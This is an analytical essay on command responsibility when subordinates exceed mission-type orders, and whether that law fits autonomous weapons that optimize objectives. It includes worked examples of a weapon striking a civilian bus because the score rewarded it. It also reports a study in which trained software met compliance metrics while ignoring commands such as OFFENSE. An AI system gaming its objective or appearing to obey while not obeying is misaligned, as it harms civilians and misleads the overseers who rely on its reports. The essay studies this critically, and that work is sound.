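# Commanders' liability when subordinates exceed mission-type orders, and whether it carries over to weapons that optimize an objective

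## Mission orders and weapons that pursue an objective

In mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the result wanted, and lets the subordinate choose the method. Such an order, called a mission-type order, contains a task, a purpose and limits. Western armies have taught this style of command for decades. It creates a legal problem because a subordinate who is free to choose the method may choose a criminal one. An act that goes beyond what the order authorized is called an excess, and a court or an inquiry must decide whether the commander is responsible for it.

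In 2026 the US military is testing software that takes similar orders. A person specifies the desired result, and the software determines which vehicles go where and, in some designs, what they strike. The rules on commanders' liability developed around human subordinates, and it is not obvious that they work for software.

### From Jena to the field manuals

Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. Samuel White, who works on international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility* (2025) that rigid central control had left the Prussians unable to match the speed and initiative of the French commanders. Over the following decades, Prussian reformers including Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and later Helmuth von Moltke developed a replacement for that system, which became known as *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission tactics".

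The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0, Mission Command* (2019) describes how the method worked. A superior gave a subordinate commander a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time frame. The subordinate then planned and fought the action, and had to adapt to what he saw on the spot, even if this meant breaking earlier instructions. Prussia tried the method in three wars between 1864 and 1870, and the German drill regulations of 1888 made it official.

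White retells a story from the second of those wars, against Austria in 1866. An officer defended himself by saying that he had only followed orders. His commander, Prince Frederick Charles, reportedly replied that the king had made him a major in the belief that he "would know when not to obey". The exchange may not have taken place, but it fits the doctrine, since the army expected the person who carried out an order to use judgment and faulted him if he didn't. White adds that the prince was promoting initiative, not distancing himself from legal blame, since no law of command responsibility existed at the time.

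Other Western forces, including Australia's, adopted mission command in the late twentieth century. The Marine Corps was the first US service to adopt it, according to *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi 2017), an essay otherwise critical of the doctrine.

### Why armies accept the loss of control

When a commander leaves the method open, the subordinate may misread the situation or do something the commander would have forbidden. Armies accept this risk because they think prescribing the method is worse. Moltke held that the advantage a commander expects from constant personal intervention is "largely illusory" because the commander takes over work that belongs to others, ruins their effectiveness and ends up with more tasks than one person can do.

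Hill and Niemi lay out the modern version of the argument. Enemies adapt, so every plan is provisional, and the two sides compete to decide faster. Information is also lost as reports move up from the front to headquarters. Headquarters must therefore either decide as quickly as the unit on the spot but with worse information, or wait for equally good information and decide later. A local commander who understands the purpose of the operation is thus better placed to decide.

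They accept the premise about adaptation but doubt most of the rest. They argue that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple won battles because nobody inside them made independent decisions, and that sensors and communications may one day give a distant headquarters a better view than the unit at the front. They also predict that automation will push control upward, because software that coordinates many machines acts too fast for a junior leader to absorb the information and usefully intervene. The meaningful decisions would then move to whoever starts the system. If that is right, automation removes some of the people between a commander's order and the strike, including some whom a court might otherwise hold to account.

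Doctrine does not give subordinates unconditional freedom. Under the U.S. Army manual, commanders should tighten or loosen control according to the situation, considering factors such as the unit's training, the level of trust, and how much legal and ethical ambiguity the task involves. For example, commanders need close control during the landing phase of an air assault but very little during a pursuit.

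### What the order contains

The July 2019 edition of the manual still appears to be in force. U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table*, a list of current doctrine dated March 2026, gives that edition for ADP 6-0 and newer ones for several other manuals. The table is an unofficial draft, so anyone who needs the exact wording for a proceeding should confirm the edition. The 2019 revision resolved a confusion that Hill and Niemi had criticized two years earlier. As Stenson and Crisco explained in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (2019), the Army had been using "mission command" for several things at once. The term now means an approach to command that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation".

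Mission orders, the manual's name for mission-type orders, are directives that emphasize to subordinates "the results to be attained, not how they ...". They are a technique for writing orders rather than a separate kind of order. A mission order still sets out the mission, the units involved, the concept of the operation, each unit's tasks and minimal coordinating instructions, but it emphasizes why each task matters.

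The manual describes the commander's intent, which is part of the order, as an "expression of the purpose of the operation and the desired military end state". It should be no longer than a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Subordinates use it to decide what to aim for when the plan fails, and it sets the limits within which they may use their initiative. The manual requires initiative within those limits, so a subordinate who cannot reach the commander, or who has only moments to seize an opportunity, must depart from the order if the intent calls for it.

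The manual's example is a letter that Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant told Sherman to break up Johnston's army, get as far as possible into enemy country and inflict "all the damage you can" on the enemy's war resources. He let Sherman decide how to do this but asked to see a plan, which Sherman sent six days later.

Taken literally, "all the damage you can" is an instruction to maximize damage. Grant could write it because Sherman would interpret it using what both men already knew about war. Mission-type orders are still deliberately incomplete in this way. Under current doctrine, commanders should leave out whatever standing procedures cover or the force commonly understands, and rely on the reader to supply it.

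### Weapons that take an objective

A person chooses the target of an ordinary guided munition, and the munition steers itself there. If it hits something else, it has malfunctioned or someone aimed it badly.

Autonomous weapons differ in that they select targets after a person has activated them. The US Defense Department's definition, as Devitt quotes it in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), covers any system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It includes systems that a person supervises and could override. The definition doesn't specify how the system selects targets, so a defensive gun that follows one fixed rule, firing at every incoming object above a certain speed, would meet it.

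An optimizing weapon chooses its own actions, including its targets, to maximize its score on an objective people have set. Suppose the objective gives one point for each enemy vehicle destroyed, and the software compares two strikes. Striking a depot should destroy 2.7 vehicles on average. Striking a column passing through a market should destroy 3.2 and kill two civilians. If civilian deaths don't affect the score, the software chooses the market strike. If the designers subtract 0.2 points for each expected civilian death, the market strike scores 2.8 and still ranks higher. If they subtract 0.3, it scores 2.6 and the software chooses the depot. A flat ban on strikes near markets would rule out the second strike regardless of its score. The weapon works without error in each case, and the people who wrote the objective and its limits determined the choice, perhaps without having considered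 markets.

Some public programs of 2026 come close to this description, though none matches it completely. In January the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". The unit buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and its partners in the challenge are the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which works on drones in large numbers. DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, asked for plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which is very nearly what a mission-type order contains.

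The sample commands are more modest. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes one that puts five craft into a formation and another that tells vehicles to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a certain line. The requirements go further. The software must adapt its plan as new information comes in and keep working when jamming or terrain cuts the link to the operator. It must also accurately show operators how much contact they have, to prevent "false assumptions of control". DroneDJ (2026) reports that the later of the competition's five phases include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

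Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the Pentagon's account of 19 November 2026 that the program has advanced and that results will become public when the challenge ends. How much choice of target the software will have is therefore still unknown. It is also unclear whether control will move up the hierarchy, as Hill and Niemi expected, because the program aims to let one ordinary servicemember without special training direct a whole group of vehicles, and that person may be quite junior.

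Who chose the target matters a great deal in classifying a weapon, and it can be hard to tell from outside. In the military's first "Swarm Forge" experiment, on 8 January 2026, a lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said that the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the contractor whose software ran the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The swarm was closer to an optimizing weapon on the narrator's account than on Auterion's, in which it coordinated a strike on targets a person had chosen.

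The other demonstration came from Scout AI. Someone typed a command into its Fury system, a large AI model made a plan, and smaller models on a ground vehicle and its drones carried it out. TechSpot reports that they found an unarmed truck and blew it up "without real-time human intervention". Scout AI says in a February 2026 press release on Fury that a human operator stays in the loop for supervision. These accounts can both be true if the operator watched and did not step in. The company's example command names a blue truck at a stated distance from an airfield, so a person had still chosen the target, by description instead of by coordinates. An order to stop all traffic on the airfield road would have left that choice to the software.

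Devitt thinks people can keep command of such systems without constantly controlling them, by making decisions in advance. The proposal is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later cannot decide. Commanders would work with a system in simulation, exercises and trials, and then record what it may do in an "advance control directive". This is a mission-type order that spells out much more of what is usually left unwritten. Devitt concedes that it is still unclear whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for this.

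### Crime, blame and the commander

A crime generally requires both an act and a mental element, meaning the intent, knowledge or awareness of risk that the particular offense demands. An officer who shells a house knowing that only civilians are inside meets both requirements, while one who honestly believes the house is an enemy post commits the same act without the intent to attack civilians. A failure to act can count as the act where the law imposes a duty to act.

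A commander can be criminally liable in two ways. Direct liability covers the commander's own acts, such as ordering a crime or committing one through a weapon or another person. Command responsibility covers failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

Military doctrine uses the word "responsible" more loosely. The U.S. Army manual says that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and that they remain "solely responsible and accountable" for what their subordinates do. A general may lose a post on that basis, but a criminal conviction requires the commander's own act or omission and the commander's own mental element.

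People also make the opposite mistake of treating the style of command as if it changed the law. White accuses the Brereton Report, the Australian inquiry into unlawful killings by special forces in Afghanistan, of doing this. The inquiry found no evidence that commanders had known of the killings or been recklessly indifferent to them, and added that close supervision of subordinates is inconsistent with mission command. White objects that a philosophy of leadership cannot override a legal duty to supervise. The passage White quotes is a little more careful than that. It gives two considerations for judging what was reasonable at the time, first that few people would have suspected elite soldiers of such acts, and then mission command. But the dispute shows that the law is unsettled in practice even when everyone carrying out the orders is human.

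Moral responsibility differs from criminal liability. On the account Devitt uses, a person deserves blame only if they were free to decide, had the knowledge and capacity to do so, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. A commander can meet these conditions without committing a crime, for instance by setting a careless objective where the law punishes only intent.

Suppose a commander orders a lieutenant to open a road by dawn, and the lieutenant does it by shelling a village he knows is full of civilians. The lieutenant chose to do this, so others can blame him and a court can try him. The commander can argue that the crime was the lieutenant's own and lay outside the order. This is the excess defense, a label for several legal rules rather than a single codified defense.

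Suppose the commander gives the same task to an optimizing weapon, and it shells the village because that plan scored highest. The villagers still die, and the attack goes just as far beyond what the commander intended. But the weapon made no choice for which it can be blamed, and no court can try it. If no human is answerable for the deaths either, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Does the law developed for subordinates like the lieutenant also work for the weapon?

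## Deciding whether the order was exceeded

A commander who claims that an order was exceeded must show that it did not cover what the executor did. This is easy with a detailed order that prescribes a route, because a map shows whether the unit's path left it. A mission-type order makes it harder because the route is left open, and some of the order's limits are in other documents or not written down.

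### Reading an order for its limits

Suppose a company commander receives an order to stop six lorries on a valley road before dawn so that the garrison they supply runs short of ammunition.

The task is to stop the lorries, which gives the company no authority to attack the garrison. The purpose allows methods that aren't in the order, such as felling trees across the road, but stopping lorries that have already unloaded would not serve it. The end state can also rule out methods. Under the U.S. Army manual, commanders may describe it in terms of the enemy, the terrain and civil considerations. If the end state includes a road that the brigade can use the next day, the company may not blow up the only bridge.

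The manual calls the means of regulating forces "control measures". These include times, boundaries between units and lines on the map that restrict fire, and the manual treats those drawn on the map as always binding. The boundary matters most, because a commander has full freedom of action inside it unless the order adds constraints. The company may therefore generally use any method the order doesn't mention.

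Under the Army's Field Service Regulation of 1905, which the manual quotes, an order should contain everything "beyond the independent authority of the subordinate" and nothing more. So an order that doesn't mention a decision leaves it to the subordinate only if the subordinate already had the authority to make it. No company commander has authority to attack civilians, and an order that doesn't mention civilians doesn't grant it.

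Rules of engagement state when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, and they often reach the unit separately from the order. Under the manual, commanders, staffs and subordinates must also comply with US and international law and, in some cases, host-nation law. These legal limits apply to every order, whether or not they are written down.

Anyone who reconstructs the limits afterward needs the order, the standing procedures it leaves out, the map overlays and the rules of engagement. The intent of the commander two levels up may also matter, because each commander's intent has to fit within it. Who issued each instruction is relevant too, because commanders can let staff officers set some control measures, but not the intent or the unit's mission statement. A staff officer therefore has no authority to radio the company a new purpose.

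It is less clear how far the plan itself limits the subordinate. NATO defines mission command as centralized intent with decentralized execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an essay on AI and command, criticizes writers who turn this into centralized planning or centralized control, because the subordinate then merely executes, as happens even in the Russian army. The essay argues that only the intent should come from above. A lieutenant who takes a different track from the one in the plan has exceeded the order if planning is central, but has acted within it if only the intent is central. The U.S. Army manual comes close to the essay's position but also counts the concept of the operation among the guidelines.

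### When a subordinate may depart from the letter

The manual calls the duty to act without fresh instructions disciplined initiative. Subordinates follow the order and the plan until these no longer suit the situation. The enemy may do something unforeseen, a more serious threat may appear, or a better chance of success may arise than the plan offered. The subordinate then considers whether the benefit of acting outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent.

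If there is time, the subordinate first reports and proposes a course of action; otherwise the subordinate acts and reports later. Under the manual, a subordinate who can't decide whether to call the commander or seize a fleeting opportunity should act, provided the action stays within the intent. The Army's 1941 field regulations warned that inaction would bring more severe censure than an error of judgment. An investigator who treats every departure from the written order as suspicious is therefore applying a standard the Army didn't set.

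American paratroopers in Sicily departed from nearly all of their plan but still served its purpose, and the manual presents what they did as a model. On the night of 9–10 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 of them far from their drop zones. They were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the 7th Army's landing. Instead, small groups attacked whatever looked German or Italian near where they came down, cut communications and set up roadblocks. Their success relied on soldiers who could tell an army post from a farmhouse without being told how.

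The manual's counterexample is the German advance through the Ardennes in May 1940. Some commanders found their assigned routes too restrictive and ignored them, which endangered the whole column's timetable. On the second day their superior, General von Kleist, blamed independent decisions by lower-level leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty. Heinz Guderian, one of Kleist's corps commanders, disobeyed or ignored several directives meant to reduce risk. This was still a breach, even though he had great success in the first week. When Guderian then offered to resign in an argument over a short pause, Kleist accepted.

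Under the manual, each control measure should have a specific purpose, such as concentrating combat power, coordinating units, preventing fire on friendly troops or complying with the law of armed conflict. The manual does not rank limits by how readily a subordinate may depart from them. A sensible test is whether the limit's purpose still applied after the situation changed. A start time meant to make two companies attack together no longer serves its purpose if one of them can't take part. A line that keeps artillery fire away from a friendly platoon is still needed when the radio fails, perhaps more than before. The commander's intent never justifies exceeding a legal limit, because the commander had no power to waive it.

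### Four kinds of departure

Departures from an order fall into four kinds. The table applies them to the valley road.

| Departure | Example | Excess? | Mostly produced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen but permitted means | The company fells trees across the road | No | Optimizers |
| Wrong target, chosen in pursuit of the purpose | It destroys a civilian bus so that the wreck blocks the road | Yes | Optimizers |
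| Breach of a stated limit | It crosses its boundary to catch the lorries sooner | Yes, unless the limit had lost its purpose and the intent required the departure | People |
| A purpose of the executor's own | It uses the raid to take revenge on a village | Yes | People |

The bus is the difficult case because no sentence in the order forbids destroying it, and the wreck would stop the lorries. Destroying it still exceeds the order, since the law limits what the order authorizes and does not allow an attack on a bus full of civilians. If a soldier honestly mistakes the bus for a lorry, the attack is still outside the order, and the mistake bears on the soldier's mental element instead. If the order had expressly protected civilian vehicles, the attack would also breach a stated limit.

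An excess does not automatically relieve the commander, but without one there is no excess defense to discuss.

The last column is based on reasoning about how people and optimizers work, since nobody has counted the cases. Training and ordinary life teach soldiers most of what an order leaves out, such as that a bus is not a supply lorry. So a soldier who goes beyond an order often knew the limit and decided it shouldn't apply, as Guderian did, or wanted something else, such as revenge or loot. Soldiers also misidentify targets and invent clever methods. The essay on AI and command makes the related point that a mismatch between intent and execution is first of all a problem between humans.

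An optimizing weapon will not exceed an order out of a grudge or for loot, and it rejects any plan that violates an absolute prohibition its designers have programmed. But it also evaluates plans that would never occur to a soldier, and it lacks the soldier's knowledge of what everyone takes for granted. It is therefore likely to find unexpected methods, some of which involve targets that no one meant to include.

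This is only a tendency. Devitt gives the example of a commander who sends a fleet of uncrewed submarines across a stretch of ocean, where they might damage a protected reef or stray into another state's waters. A submarine that strays because of a navigation error can breach a stated limit without defying the order. Software that learns by trial and error can also acquire behaviors its designers never asked for, and these may persist when the order changes, which is the closest an optimizer comes to having a purpose of its own.

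### Writing the order as an objective

To give the order to an optimizing weapon, someone has to turn it into something software can calculate. The usual form is to maximize the expected score subject to stated constraints:

maximize E[S(a)] over all available plans a, subject to gᵢ(a) ≤ bᵢ for each stated constraint i

*a* is a plan, such as a particular sequence of flights and strikes. The available plans are all those the software can generate and the weapon can physically carry out, except any that someone has removed. *S* is the score, which converts results into points. *E* is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by the software's own estimate of how likely each one is. A strike with a 70 percent chance of hitting a lorry worth 10 points therefore contributes 7. Each *g* is a quantity the software can measure, such as how far the weapon goes beyond its boundary or the time of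 its last strike, and *b* is the highest value allowed.

Boundaries and times fit the formula easily because they are already numbers. The task becomes the score that the weapon optimizes, but a purpose such as starving a garrison of ammunition is included only if the designers find a way to measure it. Rules of engagement and the law are harder to include because they depend on judgments such as whether a vehicle is civilian. Anything the order left to common understanding is lost, because the formula contains only the limits that someone wrote down.

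John Boyd, the US Air Force strategist whom the essay on AI and command quotes, described a German mission order as a contract in which the subordinate agreed to serve the superior's intent in return for wide freedom over how to do it. Boyd thought the secret of the system lay in what the two left unstated. Devitt's advance control directive is also meant as a contract, but its terms are explicit so that investigators can check the machine's conduct against them after an incident.

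A score also fixes how much one goal is worth relative to another, which a commander would normally leave to judgment. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, trained software to play a simple combat simulation that the Naval Postgraduate School had developed. A side earns points for damaging enemy units and holding cities, and loses points when the enemy does the same. If the map has one city, holding it earns 24 points per phase of the game. Destroying a unit is worth 100 points in all. Holding the city for five phases earns 120 points, which more than offsets the loss of a unit.

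The score contains no term for civilians. This is not a flaw in the experiment, because the wargame's cities are only hexagons on a map. But training on this score does not penalize software for harming civilians, which would matter if someone later used the software in a real city. A human officer given an order with the same gap would still be bound by law and know it.

Designers can add terms to the objective, but extra terms can cause trouble too. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adopts the behavior that earns the most. The program learns slowly if the only reward comes at the end of a game, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way for moves that experts consider good. The paper warns that these rewards often encourage behavior that is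 unintended or against the spirit of the game. The added rewards also prescribe part of the solution, which may keep the program from finding a better one. Commanders face the same trade-off when they prescribe a method.

### The head-on gun attacks of 2020

The contest that DeMay and colleagues describe produced a well-known case of unforeseen means. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the winner, built by the small Maryland company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

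Heron's program turned straight toward its opponent, fired its gun and veered away at the last moment. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organization, it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. It scored 213 kills against the other programs and lost 16 times. Human pilots in training normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on. The rule prevents accidents, but pilots also have a practical reason to keep away, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

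Pilots already knew of this game plan and prohibited it in training, so the article overstates its novelty in calling it "unimaginable for human pilots". A Navy squadron commander explains in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that pilots can't practice the shot and so don't develop the habit. The shot is also very difficult, because in a typical head-on pass the pilot has about three seconds to aim, fire and avoid the other aircraft. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered a rival program, also describes the tactic as difficult and not typically used by fighter pilots.

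Heron's program did not exceed its orders. Its task was to win simulated gunfights, and it did so by a method that was unforeseen but permitted. The 500-foot rule was a safety rule for people in real aircraft, and the Navy commander notes that rules of engagement played no part in the contest. If DARPA had made the 500-foot rule a condition of the contest, the same maneuver would have breached a stated limit.

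The distinction matters more once the software leaves the simulator. Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the trials, reports that the Air Force Secretary later flew in an F-16 piloted by AI from the follow-on program. Developers have to deliberately build into such an aircraft any safety rule that human pilots carry over from training. If a simulator leaves out flying debris, a close head-on kill will look better there than it would be in the air.

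### The bus in the cutting

An optimizing weapon could be given the same order, to stop six supply lorries on the valley road before dawn. Its objective gives 10 points for each lorry stopped and subtracts 1 for each munition used. The weapon can reach only two of the lorries directly. Ahead of the convoy, the road runs through a narrow cutting, where a civilian bus is passing. A wreck there would block all six lorries until after dawn.

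| Plan | Lorries stopped | Munitions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit two lorries | 2 | 2 | 20 − 2 = 18 |
| Hit the bus in the cutting | 6 | 1 | 60 − 1 = 59 |

The weapon correctly identifies the bus and hits it, without hostility toward the passengers. Neither the order nor the objective mentioned a bus, so the objective included no penalty for the passengers' deaths.

The plans differ by 41 points, so subtracting a penalty for hitting the bus reverses the choice only if the penalty is above 41. The designers would have to guess the penalty needed before anyone knew there would be a bus, and it depends on the rest of the situation. With a penalty of 50, the bus strike scores 9 and the weapon attacks the two lorries. If the convoy has eight lorries instead of six, the bus strike scores 29 after the same penalty, and the weapon hits the bus.

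Uncertainty weakens the penalty further. Suppose the designers choose 100 points, which looks more than sufficient, but the software estimates a 40 percent chance that the vehicle is a civilian bus and a 60 percent chance that it is an army truck. The expected penalty is then only 40 points. The strike scores 19, one more than hitting the two lorries, so the weapon carries it out. The weapon strikes whenever the estimated chance of a bus multiplied by the penalty is less than 41.

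A flat ban on striking civilian vehicles avoids this trade-off, but someone still has to decide how sure the software must be that a vehicle is military. The ban also covers only civilian vehicles, so with the bus excluded, the highest-scoring plan might be to bring down the side of the cutting and a house above it.

The bus strike was an excess because the weapon chose a wrong target in pursuit of the order's purpose. Leaving civilians out of a score cannot authorize what the law forbids, so the strike was outside the order even if, as someone defending the software might argue, the objective was the order's only written form and the weapon carried it out exactly. Investigators should compare the strike with the order and its legal limits to decide whether there was an excess, and with the objective to help decide whether the weapon malfunctioned. Here the weapon did what the objective specified,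 so it did not malfunction. Whether the commander should have caught the omission is a separate question that depends on what the commander had to check beforehand.

### Whether a stated limit changes anything

Even if the designers write in the missing limit and tests show that the weapon nearly always meets it, the weapon may not be obeying it. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, October 2026) reports such a case in software trained to follow commands in a simple war game, where players gather resources, build an army and fight.

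The system's strategist issued commands, and its executor moved the units. The sixteen commands fell into four groups, covering the economy, the types of unit to build, the army's posture and the use of workers. Each command set a result to achieve within a time window and left the method open, much like a mission-type order. For example, OFFENSE required the army to be in an attacking position for at least half of the window, and HARASS required a worker to stay in the enemy's half of the map for 40 consecutive checks.

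The executor's goal, which had the form described above, was to maximize performance in the game while carrying out each command successfully at least 80 percent of the time. During training, each command had a weight that rose when the command's success rate fell below 80 percent, so that compliance counted for more, and fell when the rate was above 80 percent. By the end, all sixteen commands had success rates between 75 and 100 percent.

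The researchers then tested whether the commands had any effect. In 134 games against three opponents, they froze the executor, removed the strategist and let each game run to the same kind of mid-game situation. At that point they gave either a standard set of commands or a set that differed in one command, and compared what happened next.

| Command | Success rate in training | What they measured | Standard set | With the command |
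|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | 0.82 | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| HEAVY | 0.75 | Heavy units as a share of new army units | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| RANGED | 0.80 | Ranged units as a share of new army units | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| OFFENSE | 0.79 | Position of the army (0 = own base, 1 = enemy base) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| HARASS | 0.79 | Share of workers in the enemy's half | 0.109 | 0.088 |

OFFENSE, the order to attack, didn't move the army forward, and HARASS didn't send workers into enemy territory. The small differences in the table are compatible with no effect. HEAVY had the lowest success rate of the five, yet the executor followed it in every new army unit it built.

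Leenders and colleagues give three reasons why this did not show in the success rates. First, the strategist could issue OFFENSE only once an army existed, and by then the executor was often about to meet the criterion anyway. Second, some criteria described what the executor did by default. For example, it met the HARASS criterion in 15 of 22 windows even though the command added no workers to the enemy's half. Third, the strategist rarely chose a useless command because it won no extra games, so there were few results that could reveal the problem.

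A command's name can be a poor guide to its effect. In the 1,200 games of the final evaluation, the strategist never changed the army's posture from DEFENSE, yet the system won at least 92 percent of decided games against eleven of its twelve opponents.

The difference may arise partly because the designers wired the commands for unit types directly into the part of the network that chooses what to build, whereas OFFENSE and HARASS relied on rewards. Wiring can't fully explain it, since GROW had no such wiring and worked. Strict obedience also led to defeats. Against one opponent, ordering HEAVY instead of light units turned eight wins out of eight into eight losses. The executor kept building heavy units, though a human subordinate who foresaw the losses would have had reason to depart from the order.

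The results come from a single training run in a game, so they don't show how often the problem would occur in weapons, but it could occur there too. Suppose testers simulate 100 nights on the valley road with an instruction to spare civilian vehicles, and a bus enters the cutting on five of them. A weapon that ignores the instruction and hits the bus every time still complies on 95 nights, well above a target of 80 percent. An 80 percent target would also be the wrong kind of limit, because the law protects the passengers every night.

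Leenders and colleagues recommend measuring compliance by comparing commands issued in the same situation. For the weapon, testers would replay each night on which a bus appears, once with the instruction and once without it. If the weapon hits the bus both times, the instruction was in the software but did not change what the weapon did.

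## What a subordinate's own judgment adds

A soldier sent to stop the lorries would probably leave the bus alone without being told to. The comparison between soldiers and weapons depends on how reliably soldiers show this kind of restraint. A commander can reasonably leave limits out of an order if soldiers can be relied on to supply them. Otherwise, leaving them out is risky with soldiers too, and replacing them with a weapon changes less than it seems to.

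A subordinate uses judgment to fill in limits that nobody stated, to ask the commander when an order is unclear, and to refuse an order that is unlawful. The same freedom allows a subordinate to commit a crime that nobody ordered. One American officer did most of these things within about three months.

### Major Waller on Samar

In September 1901, during the Philippine–American War, Filipino fighters killed nearly fifty US soldiers in a surprise attack at Balangiga, on the island of Samar. Brigadier General Jacob Smith then sent Major Littleton Waller and a battalion of Marines to subdue the south of the island. According to court-martial testimony, Smith told Waller that he wanted no prisoners, that he wanted everyone capable of bearing arms killed, and that "the more you kill and burn, the better it will please me". Waller asked for a minimum age, and Smith set it at ten.

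Smith's order has the form of an objective to maximize. An optimizing weapon given that objective would score higher with every person killed and every house burned, and the objective sets no limit. Waller passed on a narrower order without openly refusing Smith's, telling his officers that the Marines were not making war on women and children.

Waller kept children out of Smith's order, but the narrower order was still brutal. He reported that in eleven days his men killed 39 people and burned 255 houses. In January 1902, ill after a disastrous march across the island, he ordered his men, on his own initiative, to shoot eleven captive Filipino porters without trial because he suspected them of treachery. A court-martial tried him for murder and acquitted him.

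Waller's question about the age limit also made Smith state what he meant. When the exchange came out at Waller's trial, the Army court-martialed Smith. The court convicted him of conduct prejudicial to good order and military discipline but sentenced him only to an admonition, and President Theodore Roosevelt then retired him. A different major might have carried out the order as spoken. Roosevelt wrote that violent talk by a senior officer is likely to incite wrongdoing by subordinates with weak wills or strong passions.

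Much of this account comes from officers who had their own conduct to defend. It shows that a subordinate can correct a criminal order, but not how often subordinates do, because it is one case.

### How often soldiers' judgment fails

In 2006 the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, mostly from units that had seen heavy combat. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property when it wasn't necessary. Only 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Between a quarter and a third said they had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond.

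These figures are self-reported, and some respondents may have hidden what they did even on an anonymous form. "Mistreatment" includes a kick or a broken door, so the 10 percent is not a rate of war crimes. The survey also had no question about whether anyone had ordered the acts. Still, the results suggest that a commander can't simply rely on soldiers to know the limits and to speak up when someone crosses them.

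Training appears to help. In a 2011 *Lancet* paper, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues studied an infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. Seven to eight months into a fifteen-month deployment, the brigade's leaders showed their soldiers film clips and discussed them. The researchers compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers before the training with answers from 421 soldiers three months after it. The share who reported unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent.

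The study had no untrained comparison group, so other changes over the same months may explain part of the difference. Training also teaches soldiers which answers their leaders want to hear. Even at face value, the result means about four in ten soldiers would not say they would report a comrade. Judgment was also least reliable among the soldiers who needed it most, since the strongest predictor of misconduct was how much combat a soldier had seen.

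The people in command therefore partly shape a soldier's judgment. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, calls soldiers autonomous weapon systems in their own right, because they reason for themselves within limits set by training and command. Basic training lays the foundation, and the unit's commander builds on it, which is also a legal duty. Corn argues that a field commander has no such influence on the reasoning of an autonomous weapon. The closest human equivalent is a replacement sent into combat straight from basic training, and even that soldier begins to absorb the unit's habits.

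### Refusing an unlawful order

Philosophers who object to autonomous weapons often cite a soldier's ability to refuse orders. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a weapon without moral judgment cannot resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Johnson and Axinn argue that robots have no values of their own by which to judge an order unlawful.

Heller, who has advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, quotes and rejects both arguments in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Heller replies that soldiers can refuse illegal orders but seem far more likely to carry them out. Engineers could instead build the basic rules of war into a weapon so that no operator or commander could override them. Such a weapon would not attack any target it had classified as civilian, whoever gave the order. One design Heller cites would let people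 change these rules only with the permission of two key holders.

Heller infers from the number of civilians whom armed forces deliberately kill that soldiers mostly obey unlawful orders. He cites a count of 20 conflict locations in which more than 1,000 civilians die this way each year. That number can't establish how often soldiers refuse, because an order that everyone refuses causes no deaths and often leaves no record. Suppose 20 units massacre villagers on orders. The death toll is the same whether commanders gave such orders to 25 units, of which 80 percent obeyed, or to 200, of which 10 percent did. The deaths Heller cites also include some that nobody ordered. Heller is right that refusal is an unreliable safeguard, but nobody knows whether soldiers obey unlawful orders more often than they refuse them.

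Whether subordinates refuse independently or together matters as well as how many refuse. At My Lai in 1968, most of an American company took part in a massacre or stood by, but a few soldiers refused to fire. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and fleeing villagers and reported the killing. If each of ten soldiers independently had a 30 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Real soldiers take cues from one another, so the true figure is lower, but they do differ. Ten copies of the same software in the same situation will tend to refuse together or comply together, which is an advantage if the built-in rule works but a serious problem if it doesn't.

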